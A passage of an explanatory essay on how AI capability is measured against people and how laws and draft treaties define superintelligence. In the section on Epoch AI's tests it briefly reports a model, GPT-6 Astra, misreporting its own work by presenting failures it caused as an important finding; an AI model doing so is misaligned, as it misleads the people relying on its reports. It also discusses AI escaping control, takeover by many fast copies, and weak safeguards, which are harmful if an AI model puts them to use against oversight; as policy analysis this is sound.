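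The human standard here is a different specialist for each project, and no individual could meet it on all of them. If the projects were spread evenly across their 23 categories, a freelancer who did flawless work in one category and could do nothing else would score about 4%. A cap at the level of one specialist would then have allowed Manus in October 2025 but not Fable 5 nine months later.

### Time horizons

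METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, uses human performance as a clock. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, and runs a model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve for the model's chance of success:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a professional needs for the task, β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the S-shaped function that the ECI also uses. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) report in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019, or slightly more than tripled each year.

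Few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time, and the horizon shrinks quickly at higher standards. METR's data also fit a simpler model in which an AI is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task:

P(success) = (1/2)^(t/h)

Under this formula, a model with a ten-hour horizon would have an 80% chance of success on tasks of about 3.2 hours and a 99% chance on tasks of about nine minutes. Margondai and colleagues give a somewhat shorter horizon at 80%, about a quarter of the original. An eight-hour cap could therefore permit or forbid the same model, depending on the reliability it specified.

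METR found broadly similar doubling rates for time horizons in nine domains, but the horizons themselves differed widely, and visual computer use was far behind software. If two fields grow at the same rate, the one behind stays behind by the same amount of time. A field whose horizon is a sixteenth as long as another's is four doublings behind, or 28 months if horizons double every seven months.

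The method fails for some kinds of work. The Center for AI Safety found that AI success on the Remote Labor Index does not fall as projects take people longer. Models could not yet transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but they could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. Without a decline in success, there is no meaningful project length at which success drops to 50%.

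A horizon also doesn't measure how a model compares with people, because it records how long professionals take but not how often they would fail. The result of a direct comparison can depend on the time allowed. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from 2024, the best agents at the time scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. Margondai and colleagues take these results from Stanford's AI Index. Current agents would do better, but a cap at expert level would have forbidden the earlier agents based on the two-hour results and permitted them based on the 32-hour results.

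### Work that the measures leave out

All three measures leave out physical work. GDPval's 60% rule excludes mainly manual occupations, and the Remote Labor Index covers only work that freelancers can deliver online. Robots succeed at 12% of real household tasks, according to the 2026 AI Index, as cited by Margondai and colleagues. If physical work counted, every system would look much further from human level.

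GDPval also does little to test whether a model can work out the context that employees pick up on the job, because its requests include the information the model needs. Graders rated 89% of the requests as well specified. Patwardhan and colleagues tried shorter requests, less than half the original length on average, that did not explain where to find data or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on these, mainly because it struggled to work out the context.

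Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's jobs, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two met 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a manager would have rejected or revised the work on every task. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then reported the failures as an important finding about the models it was studying.

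Third, both benchmarks omit long collaboration. The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring, project management and anything else that requires talking to a client or working in a team. GDPval excludes communication between people. Both give a model one chance to deliver, so neither tests whether it could take criticism for six months and still remember what the client disliked in the first week.

Because of these gaps, a law against "human level on GDPval" could forbid a system that no employer could use to replace a member of staff. Mollick's definition in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) requires an AI to be as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He considers Fable 5.2 "almost" there but acknowledges the same limitation, since his definition leaves out most actual jobs.

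### One model, two verdicts

GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. A 50% cap would have prohibited the model if based on GDPval, but allowed it by a wide margin if based on the Remote Labor Index.

Many GDPval tasks end in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, formats that suit language models. The Remote Labor Index has much more 3D design, video and audio work, where a worker has to look at or listen to the result and fix what is wrong. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures to agents not being able to check their work in this way.

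A whole project also has more places to fail. Suppose it has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and the model is equally reliable at each. Automation rates of 2.5%, 15.8% and 41.3% then correspond to per-step success rates of 69%, 83% and 92%. Steady improvement in the steps can therefore look like a sudden jump in finished projects. This may be why scores on the Remote Labor Index rose rapidly while *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found broad, continuous improvement, with little sign of abrupt jumps in particular kinds of work. That study used more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks.

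How graders give credit also matters. Epoch AI's 65% is an average over criteria, so a model can earn most marks on every task and still complete none of them acceptably. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither of these newer models met the employee standard, although they had the two highest scores on the ECI.

Matching a model's capability profile to the demands of a job might predict such failures. Employers, like examiners, take many basic abilities for granted in people, but an AI may lack one of them. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, asked 410 employees in six fields how much their work depends on each of 18 capabilities, such as working memory and understanding other people. The answers were similar across activities, while the AI systems were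 strong in some capabilities and weak in others. A weakness in one widely needed capability could therefore limit a model in many occupations. However, the method is for choosing promising uses to try out, and its scores don't show whether a model is good enough to do the job.

### Weights that change as AI improves

Counting projects and counting dollars give different results even on a fixed test. In October 2025, Manus completed 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index projects, but those projects were worth only $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%. Measured automation would have been about half as high under a cap based on the value of the work as under one based on the number of projects.

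Automation then changes the value of the work it takes over. Suppose an economy spends half its wage bill on accounting and half on nursing, and an AI learns to do all the accounting at a tenth of the price. If people buy the same amount of both as before, accounting falls from 50% of spending to about 9%. Measured by current spending, the AI now does a much smaller share of all valuable work, even though it is as capable as before. If people bought ten times as much accounting because it was cheaper, its share would stay at 50%.

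In the first case, a cap on "most economically valuable work" loosens as AI systems succeed. Workers also move into jobs that AI does less well, and those jobs then count for more. The newsletter Import AI (2026) discusses the July results in these terms, comparing the growth of AI capability with the growth of people's comparative advantage, meaning the work in which they are least outmatched. The same thing happened on a small scale in Epoch AI's test. Its researchers removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, so the score now covers only work that AI has not yet taken over.

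Fixing the weights at a stated date would stop this drift. Mazeika and colleagues do this with a measure they call autoflation, the fall in the cost of completing the original set of projects when each goes to the cheapest worker, human or AI, who can do it. Like a price index with a fixed basket of goods, it goes out of date as new kinds of work appear. They argue that this problem may be smaller for AI than for earlier machines, because a system with general skills might also be able to do the jobs that displaced workers move into, which a calculator could not.

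### "Most economically valuable work" as a ceiling

A regulator using OpenAI's phrase would have to decide whether "most" refers to tasks, hours or wages, and whether "humans" means typical workers or the best ones. A developer could also easily claim an exemption by requiring a person to approve each step and arguing that the system was therefore not "highly autonomous".

Even a precise version of this ceiling would permit very capable systems, as a ban on Level 2 of the DeepMind scale would. If "most" means more than half of all work, measured by wages, a system could outperform every living person at 49% of it and still be legal. GDPval's 44 occupations account for less than a third of the roughly $10 trillion paid in US wages each year, so a system that beat every professional in all of them would still be legal.

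Wages are also a poor guide to danger. Mathematicians are a tiny part of the workforce, so a system that proves the Riemann hypothesis would barely change a total weighted by wages. Engineering a pandemic pathogen does not appear in wage statistics, although some lawful research that uses the same skills does. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) consider it a mistake to choose test fields by their share of GDP. Their benchmark leaves out government and real estate and includes cybersecurity, biology, chip design and AI research that speeds up further AI research. They chose these fields because they expect the best models to have the most impact there, but a regulator worried about catastrophes would probably choose many of the same ones.

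Defenders of an economic ceiling can reply that the range of paid work a system can do tracks its effect on the world much better than test scores do. Models were beating experts at science questions in 2024, yet Hong and colleagues observe that AI's economic impact has grown more slowly than its list of benchmark victories. GDPval's timing figures help explain why. GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times as fast as a professional, but an expert who checked each result and redid the failures would cut their working time by only about 11%. With GPT-5.2's higher score and the same checking time, the saving would be about 43%, still far less than the raw speed suggests.

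A system that could do most paid work without help would have to plan, use tools, notice its own mistakes and keep working for weeks. It would need much the same abilities to run a company, or to keep itself running after people tried to stop it. While systems remain well below that level, society depends on people for most of what it does, and people keep the practical power to refuse or intervene. The range of paid work that systems can do is a much better indicator of this dependence than a high exam score.

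This is a good argument for capping breadth when the worry is mass unemployment or a gradual loss of human control. It is much weaker when the worry is one catastrophic act, because an act like breaking into a power grid takes a few skills at a very high level and almost none of the other skills people are paid for. A ceiling on economic breadth would need to be combined with separate limits on those few skills.

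## AI systems limited to imitating people

All the measures so far apply to a system that a developer has already built. Some researchers would instead design a system to copy people, so that it stays within human limits from the start. One way is to assemble human-like reasoning from parts that engineers understand. Another is imitation learning, which trains a system to predict what a person would do next.

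### Cognitive emulation

*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, proposes building systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". These systems would copy the steps of human thought, but not the neurons that carry them out. A component could be a neural network or ordinary code, as long as it produced what a human mind would and did nothing unexplained in the background.

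Conjecture uses "Magic" for any computation that works without anyone understanding how, which covers most of modern machine learning and a good deal of human intuition. It wants engineers to use as little Magic as possible and to keep track of where they use it. It argues that engineers who understand the parts can predict what the whole system will be able to do and keep it within the human range. On its website, Conjecture describes building systems component by component and using language models sparingly.

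The test for AI systems limited to imitating people is whether anyone could replace the people in an organisation with emulations without breaking the organisation or drastically changing how it behaves. If so, laws and institutions that assume human abilities would keep working.

Unlike a cap on scores, this rule would forbid a language model that did worse than people at everything if nobody understood how it worked. But a system that people understand can still exceed human level. Engineers put a lot of custom work into IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The human limit therefore depends on requiring the system to reason as people do, which is the least detailed part of the proposal.

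Conjecture argues that we know from long experience where human thinking works tolerably well and how it usually fails. It does not claim that people are inherently safe, and it concedes that a malicious or careless user could still do great harm with an emulation.

### Whose reasoning and whose limits

Conjecture does not say which people an emulation should copy. Its argument relies on our species' familiarity with human thought, and it describes the target range only as "human(ish)". Its examples of human ability include scientists who design experiments, paid workers, and speedrunners, who compete to finish video games as fast as possible. Few people could do all three well, so a system that could would already be unusual by human standards.

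Leahy and Alfour (2024), in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, made cognitive emulation the last of five phases in Conjecture's plan for building AI more like ordinary software. They want AI to carry out the kind of instructions one could write on a sheet of paper for an intern. But a major milestone of the emulation phase is to collect the techniques, many of them spread by word of mouth, that mathematicians use in difficult proofs. Interns and research mathematicians are very different reference groups. Leahy and Alfour left the questions of what human cognition is and how to achieve it for "another day".

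Leahy and Alfour's plan would limit the difficulty of each task a system learns, but not the number of tasks. One of their inspirations is Voyager, a system in which GPT-4 plays the video game Minecraft by writing small programs, saving them and reusing them in later ones. People can read the programs, so the system can learn more tasks without relying on a more powerful black box. Leahy and Alfour call adding more tasks of similar difficulty horizontal scaling.

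Human limits are also hard to locate. A commenter on *Cognitive Emulation* pointed out that people were bad at arithmetic until they invented positional numerals, and then became surprisingly good at it with the same brains. An emulation might find more methods like this, and its developers could not predict how capable it would become. Other commenters objected that the post gave too little detail to evaluate, or that less careful developers would finish first.

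### Chess models that beat the players they copied

Imitation learning has a clearer reference group, because the training data record whose behaviour the system copies. The 2025 survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* defines the expert being copied as any experienced agent, "human or otherwise". It also mentions the common puzzle of how a system that merely mimics an expert could do better than that expert.

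In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on game records from the chess website Lichess. Each model's training data included only games by players up to a certain rating. The models learned to predict the next character in a record without being given the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings.

| Highest rating in the training games | Model's best rating | Better than every player it copied? |
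|---|---|---|
| 1000 | About 1450 to 1500 | Yes |
| 1300 | About 1500 | Yes |
| 1500 | Not above its limit | No |

The first result is a large gain. A player rated 1500 would expect to take about 95% of the points against one rated 1000.

The gain depended on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks something other than its most likely move. Under the standard formula, a model that gives a move probability p plays it in proportion to p^(1/τ), where τ is the temperature. Suppose a model gives the best move 40% and two others 30% each. It plays the best move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 90% of the time at 0.1. The models beat their training limits only at low temperatures, and the ratings of about 1500 came at 0.001, where a model nearly always plays its top choice.

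Most of the improvement came from a few positions. For the model with the 1000 limit, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Zhang and colleagues explain that weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder. A model that rarely plays unlikely moves avoids many of these blunders.

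They think the third model failed because its training games were less varied. In common positions, the players in its data agreed more often on what to play, so there were fewer individual errors to remove. That fits their measurements, though they could only measure positions that occurred in many games.

A developer who relied on the training games to keep a model at a rating of 1000 would therefore have ended up at least about 450 points too high. Users can also change the temperature after training. If a regulator tested the model only at a temperature of 1 and approved it, anyone could lower the temperature and have a stronger player than the one the regulator tested.

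### How a vote removes errors

At low temperature, an imitator's output is in effect a vote among the people it learned from. Suppose five players face the same five positions. Each finds the best move in four and blunders in one, and no two blunder in the same position. A vote would pick the best move in all five positions, although each player is right only 80% of the time.

In each position, four of the five players choose the best move, so a model that learns from them gives that move a probability of 80%. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the best move 80% of the time, like the players. At a temperature near zero, it always plays the most popular move, which is the best one every time.

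If all five blundered in the same position, the vote would be wrong there too, and the model would stay at 80%. Voting can also make the model worse. If three of the five played the same wrong move in a position, the model would find the best move there 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, but never at a temperature near zero.

The best move can win a vote without a majority, however. If three players out of ten choose it and the other seven each choose a different move, it still gets the most votes. The group can then be right even though most of its members are wrong.

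Zhang and colleagues proved that lowering the temperature is necessary for a model to outscore the best player in their simplest setting, where each player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position. A perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 earns the players' average score, which can't be higher than the best player's.

### Other ways to surpass the sources

People write more about some subjects than others, which gives an imitator an advantage that does not depend on temperature. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 10% in the other's. On a test split evenly between the fields, each scores 50%. If each writes 90% of the texts in their own field, a model that imitates those texts at temperature 1 scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. If each wrote half of the texts in both fields, the model would score 50%.

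Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this skill selection, and call the removal of individual errors skill denoising. They tested both by training small language models on texts by simulated experts about fictional people and places:

- For denoising, each expert knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. A model that learned from 100 of them answered more than 80% of questions correctly.
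- For selection, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts. The model came close to perfect accuracy when there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

They also tested skill generalization, in which a model combines facts known by different experts. A question might require one fact from each of two experts, so neither could answer it alone. The model got 34% of such questions right, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it got more than 60% right.

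The experiments used made-up facts and small models, so they show that these effects are possible but don't measure their size in commercial systems. They are still relevant to cognitive emulation, because a system that had collected proof techniques from hundreds of mathematicians would have more of them than any one mathematician, even though every technique came from a human.

A model can also improve by learning from the answers it gives most often. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a method that samples a model's answers to a question and picks the most common one. A frozen copy of the model is given that answer and guides the training of the model itself, which is not given it. The gains were concentrated on problems that the model had rarely or never solved before this training. In 41 of 1,493 cases, or about 3%, the answers agreed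 on a wrong answer, and training can reinforce such mistakes. The method works only for questions with a definite final answer. The paper suggests that restricting a model to human data at first does not limit what it can later learn from its own answers, though it did not study imitation of people.

None of this work shows an imitator inventing something that no person could. Zhang and colleagues state that removing errors is not evidence of novel solutions, and Abreu and colleagues leave the discovery of new skills outside their framework. But an imitator that exceeds every person in its training data is enough to disprove the claim that imitation caps ability at their level.

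### Speed, copies and memory

Even an imitator that never gave a better answer than a human expert could differ greatly from one in how much work it did. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence, each of which would need a limit of its own:

| Advantage | What it allows | What a cap would have to limit |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Reading several books in seconds | Amount read and written per hour |
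| Processing speed | More reasoning in the same time | Computation per hour |
| Working memory and memorisation | Keeping far more material in use than a person can | Amount of material available at once |
| Lossless replication | Starting copies that have the same memories | Copies running at once, across all operators |
| Shared experience | Passing one copy's learning to the others | Pooling of what copies learn |
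| Substrate independence | Moving to faster computers, or running across several | Total hardware, wherever it is |

Breadth needs a further limit, since one system can be an expert in many fields.

Suppose a system matches one expert at each task but works a hundred times as fast, and its operator runs a thousand copies day and night. In a year, the copies would do 1,000 × 100 × 8,760 hours of expert work, or 876 million hours. About 44,000 experts, each working 2,000 hours a year, would need ten years to do as much. Genewein and colleagues use labour on this scale to illustrate superintelligence. Yet each copy would pass a test that allowed answers up to expert level.

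The total overstates what the system could achieve. Copies of one system share its blind spots, so they correct each other less well than different people would. Extra copies also help only with work that can be split up, and some work has to wait for the outside world. If an expert's ten-year project includes one year of waiting for laboratory results, the other nine years shrink to about 33 days, but the project still takes 13 months.

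In other cases, an AI system can solve harder problems by making more attempts. Suppose an expert has a 1% chance of solving a problem in one attempt, and a computer can check the answer, as it can with a formal proof. If a thousand copies of an AI that matches the expert make independent attempts, at least one will almost certainly succeed. In practice the attempts would not be fully independent, but the copies could still regularly solve problems that the expert usually fails to solve.

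Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, does not think limiting AI to human-level intelligence is enough to make it safe. On Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), he imagined thousands of copies of an AI as intelligent as the mathematician John von Neumann, running at ten times human speed and without mercy or concern. He thought a thousand of them would probably be enough to destroy the world, or at least start a third world war.

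Conjecture's substitution test might catch such a system. Replacing one clerk with one emulation at human speed could leave an office much as it was, but replacing ten clerks with a thousand fast copies would change it completely. Applied strictly, the test limits speed and numbers as well as the quality of reasoning. But Conjecture also hopes emulations will vastly accelerate AI safety research, which would be hard at human speed and in human numbers. It does not explain how to reconcile this hope with the test.

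A regulator could cap speed multiplied by the number of copies, but would need a separate limit on speed. Ten copies at a hundred times human speed do as many hours of work as a thousand at human speed, but finish a sequential job a hundred times sooner. Testing one copy doesn't show how many others are running, so the regulator would have to monitor data centres, which it could not do for a model that anyone can download.

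A limit on hardware would have to become stricter over time. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that better algorithms alone make models about three times as efficient to run each year. At that rate, hardware that runs a thousand copies of a model today would run 243,000 equally capable copies in five years.

### Imitation as a limit on the kind of reasoning

Imitation may still make a system safer by limiting how it pursues its goals. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) note that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction. A system that took control and let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation of a person, so training it to imitate people well pushes it away from that behaviour.

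Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in 2023 that a system that can simulate a person making plans must contain the ability to plan, so it might use that ability to take over. Cohen and Hutter reply that predicting people requires only human planning, which is fairly good but a bit lazy, and not the kind that would seize every available resource to make success more certain. They add that simulating a plan is different from carrying it out.

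The chess results do not contradict this, because a model that plays better than the people it copied by avoiding blunders gains no new reason to seek power. But they do show that a low temperature makes a system differ from any one person, so the argument is strongest when the operator makes no such changes.

Cohen and Hutter contrast systems that imitate people with systems trained to be as competent as possible through reinforcement learning, or training by reward. They want regulators to restrict advanced long-term planners trained this way without putting the same burden on imitators. The rule would depend on how developers trained a system, so regulators could avoid choosing a human score as the threshold.

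An exemption for AI systems limited to imitating people would not cover the leading language models. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all the most advanced ones as reinforcement learners. Developers penalise these models for straying too far from an earlier version that only predicts text, but the paper shows that this penalty can be an unreliable safeguard.

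The case for imitation is also weaker when there are many fast copies. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2022) proved that if an event would be unlikely with a human demonstrator in charge, its probability can also be bounded with the imitator in charge. This is valuable for one imitator doing one person's work. But suppose an expert would cause a disaster once in 100,000 working years, and the imitator is exactly as careful. The thousand copies in the example would do 438,000 working years of work each year, so they would cause more than four disasters a year on average. Because the copies are identical, they might also all make the same mistake at once.

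## Human comparisons in legal and treaty definitions of superintelligence

A ban on superintelligence caps AI systems at some level above human ability. That level depends on a few words in the definition that specify which humans a system has to beat, by how much, and at how many tasks. Campaigners, senators and treaty drafters have chosen these words very differently.

### Which humans and how many tasks

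The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025, is the best-known call for a ban. It calls for governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until most scientists agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The sentence that makes this demand does not define superintelligence, but a paragraph of context above it describes the goal of many leading AI companies as systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

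The statement is a petition with no legal force. PauseAI, a campaign group, put the number of signatories at more than 110,000 in March 2026. The institute wanted a short text that would show how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, and people can sign such a text without agreeing on a threshold. A legislature that copied it would have to define a threshold, and could not rely on everyday usage to do so. In September 2026 the US administration renamed AI "Super Intelligence", which applies the term to any AI, however weak, and removes the comparison with people.

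The phrase "all humans" can mean each person separately or everyone together. No individual can design a modern airliner, but a large company can. On the first reading, a system outperforms all humans at this task once it does better than the best engineer working alone, which is a very low bar. On the second reading, it has to design airliners better than a company such as Airbus does.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, sets a lower bar. The second of the three traits it gives artificial superintelligence is the ability to "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks". A system could meet this criterion by only equaling humans, and on just over half of domains or tasks. The bill doesn't specify which humans to use for the comparison. The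 leading models of late 2026 might well meet this part of the definition if "human" means the median adult, but they would have a much harder time if it means the best expert in each domain.

The phrase "domains or tasks" also leaves it unclear which of the two to count. Suppose a list has ten domains and 100 tasks, and 60 of the tasks belong to mathematics and programming. A system that matches people only in those two domains would match them on 60% of the tasks but in only 20% of the domains.

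The bill's opening section also refers to AI advancing toward "human-level capabilities in virtually all domains". Since "virtually all" is more than the "most" in the bill's superintelligence test, a system could match people in enough domains to meet that test before it reached human level. The senators probably did not intend this, but courts have to work from the bill's wording.

To meet the definition, a system must also be able to work autonomously and effectively for long stretches towards broad objectives, and it must potentially be able to change itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. Because all three traits are required, a system that beat every living person in every domain but lost track of its goal after an hour would not count as a superintelligence. The senators partly closed this gap by including systems that someone could "easily" modify to have the missing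 trait. This would probably cover a system whose developer left out a memory tool that any user could add back.

However, very little in the bill depends on the definition. A developer's duties depend on how much computing power it used in training, and the Department of Energy would then test the system. The department would also advise Congress on whether superintelligence was likely and how to respond, including possible nationalisation. A vague definition does less harm in that advice than it would in a criminal offence.

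In June 2026, LegisLetter's tracking page *S. 2938* still listed the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025 as the latest action. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### A jagged system and a chess program

If a regulator listed 100 fields, a jagged system might outperform every living person in 95 of them, including mathematics, programming and biology, but do worse than most adults in the other five, including reading clocks. A chess program would outperform everyone in one field and be able to do nothing in the other 99.

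| A ban on AI that outperforms humans at... | Jagged system | Chess program |
|---|---|---|
| all tasks | Permitted | Permitted |
| essentially all tasks | Unclear | Permitted |
| most tasks | Forbidden | Permitted |
| any task | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Informal definitions often use the phrase "all tasks." Suleyman (2025), writing for Microsoft AI in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, describes AGI as the point at which an AI can match human performance at all tasks, and superintelligence as going far beyond that. By this standard the jagged system is not even AGI, because it can't read a clock as well as most adults. A ban that used "all" would work like the minimum rule, so a single weak field, however trivial, would keep the system legal.

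A ban on AI that outperforms humans at "any task" would have covered IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, as well as every pocket calculator. Genewein and colleagues avoid this by requiring superhuman ability across virtually all tasks. They explicitly exclude AlphaGo and AlphaFold, which are superhuman only in single domains.

Nobody has specified what percentage of fields counts as "essentially all". The jagged system is a superintelligence if the threshold is 90% but not if it is 99%. The system's own percentage also depends on how the regulator divides the fields. If the regulator merges the five weak fields into one called "perception", the system outperforms people in 95 of 96 fields, or 99%. If it splits each weak field into ten, the figure falls to 95 of 145, or 66%. A developer and a regulator could each produce a reasonable-looking list that gave the answer they wanted.

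"Most" is the hardest of these quantifiers to game, because it gives the same result in all three cases: even 66% is a majority. But a definition that uses it can still exclude a system that outperforms everyone in 49 of 100 fields, including those that matter for building weapons. If the bar is the median adult, the definition can also include a harmless system that is slightly better than that adult at 51 easy tasks.

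### A definition by outcome

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that has long warned about superintelligence. The introduction uses a conventional definition, "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". The draft treaty instead defines an AI as superintelligent, without counting tasks, if its abilities are superhuman enough that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

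This definition handles both test cases better. A system that could kill everyone would be banned even if it was bad at reading clocks, and the chess program would stay legal. The treaty also doesn't need a reference group, although the word "superhuman" could still create a loophole. If a company ran many thousands of copies of a system only as good as a human expert, the copies together might be able to destroy humanity, but the company's lawyers could argue that no copy was superhuman.

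The main difficulty is that nobody can safely test for it. A regulator can't let a system try to destroy humanity, and any estimate of its chances would depend on which tools it could reach and how people would respond. Scher and colleagues therefore add a presumption that any developer who exceeds the treaty's training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Those limits are amounts of computing power, so inspectors would not have to prove anything about human ability.

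The draft treaty's limits are deliberately low. Nobody knows how much more progress it would take to produce superintelligence, so the draft also bans activities that "materially advance" toward it. The aim is to stop AI development before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research, because such a system might improve itself faster than people could react. The treaty is therefore much stricter than its definition suggests. It would forbid a new training run on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that was far from being able to destroy humanity. Yet it would preserve access to existing applications considered safe, so a model already in service could be more capable than any new one developers could legally train.

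The draft also defines AI broadly, as any computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning or action. Scher and colleagues concede that this may be too broad and needs refining to exclude spellcheckers. They chose a broad definition because a ban on machine learning alone might push researchers towards new methods that it did not cover.

### Who decides

Who applies a vague definition can matter as much as who wrote it. The Future of Life Institute's statement does not name a body to decide when scientists have reached a consensus or the public has bought in. Under the Senate bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the advanced systems that developers must submit for testing, but it would take effect only if a joint resolution of Congress became law. The bill would give the Secretary no comparable power over the definition of superintelligence.

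Two draft treaties from MIRI's work share a definition of superintelligence but give decisions to different councils. One is by Scher and colleagues. The other, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The definitions in its *Article II* include the same test of whether an AI could destroy humanity. It would create an international agency with a 15-member council, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states. Most of the council's decisions would need a simple majority. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the council starts with only the United States and China, and both have to agree.

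Both designs let the agency's director-general change the training limits for 30 days in an emergency. Suppose the United States wants to keep an emergency tightening and China does not. In the first design, eight of 15 votes would decide the matter, even if China objected. In the second, the change would lapse after the 30 days. Scher and colleagues prefer a small council because fewer parties can act faster, and because any deal needs both countries anyway. In both designs, the limits could change without a treaty amendment, so what the treaty forbade in practice would depend more on the council than on the definition of superintelligence.

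Both treaties are still proposals. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not exist. In its *Summary* (May 2026), MIRI expects governments to start with much smaller steps, the first being a joint US–Chinese commitment not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

The campaign group ControlAI wants a similar ban. Its plan, *A Narrow Path*, would first prevent superintelligence for 20 years. According to its introduction, nobody has a method for controlling an entity more intelligent than "us", which could mean the average person, the best experts or humanity as a whole. Researchers would build a "science and metrology of intelligence" (metrology is the study of measurement) only in a later phase, so the ban would have to work for years before anyone could reliably measure what it forbids.

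The group was still campaigning for a treaty in June 2026, when its chief executive published *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026). In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour oppose a ban on new American data centres because it would not address the danger directly and someone could still build dangerous AI. They want governments to prohibit superintelligence itself. They may be right about data centres, but a ban on superintelligence needs a definition that inspectors can apply, whereas anyone can see whether a company is building a data centre.

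Some rights in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, which its charter defines by economically valuable work. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. A panel can settle a dispute between two companies even if the standard is vague, but it would suit a ban less well because a developer needs to know before training a system whether the result will be legal.

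### Organisations as the reference group

One way to resolve the ambiguity in "all humans" is to compare AI with people working together. Genewein and colleagues compare it with large groups of experts and count a group's best result, whether it comes from one brilliant member or from many people cooperating. They chose groups because a single superintelligence might consist of millions of copies acting in parallel, which would make a comparison with one person hard to interpret.

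Genewein and colleagues illustrate their threshold with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using 2010 technology. The system would have to beat them reliably and finish perhaps ten times sooner. The threshold does not have to be exact for their purposes, because they treat intelligence as a continuum and want to study the path from AGI to something far above it. A law that caps AI capabilities would need an exact threshold, and theirs is far too high for that use. A system that outperformed a thousand experts in every field would still be legal if ten thousand experts could beat it.

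A human baseline would also be impossible to obtain. At $100,000 per expert per year, having 20,000 experts work on one problem for ten years would cost $20 billion. Even if a system solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for a century, nobody would know whether 20,000 of them, well organised and working on nothing else, could have solved it in ten years.

Genewein and colleagues considered an alternative definition, human obsolescence, under which a system would be superintelligent if it performed as well alone as with the help of a large group of people. They rejected it because it might be even harder to meet, and because readers might conclude that people had become useless, even though it would still take people to get useful work out of the system.

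The rejected version has advantages as a cap. A regulator could test it one field at a time by giving the same problems to the system alone and to the system with expert reviewers. It also fits the reason for having a cap, because if good reviewers can't improve a system's answers, they probably can't catch its mistakes either. The test would need hard problems, though, since reviewers can't improve a correct answer to an easy one.

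### The convex hull of human abilities

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) also compares AI with groups of people, but in an economic model of how firms would change as AI improves. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, co-wrote both papers. In the model, each person has a score in every field, and a team's score in a field is the average of its members' scores. The convex hull is the set of all possible team averages.

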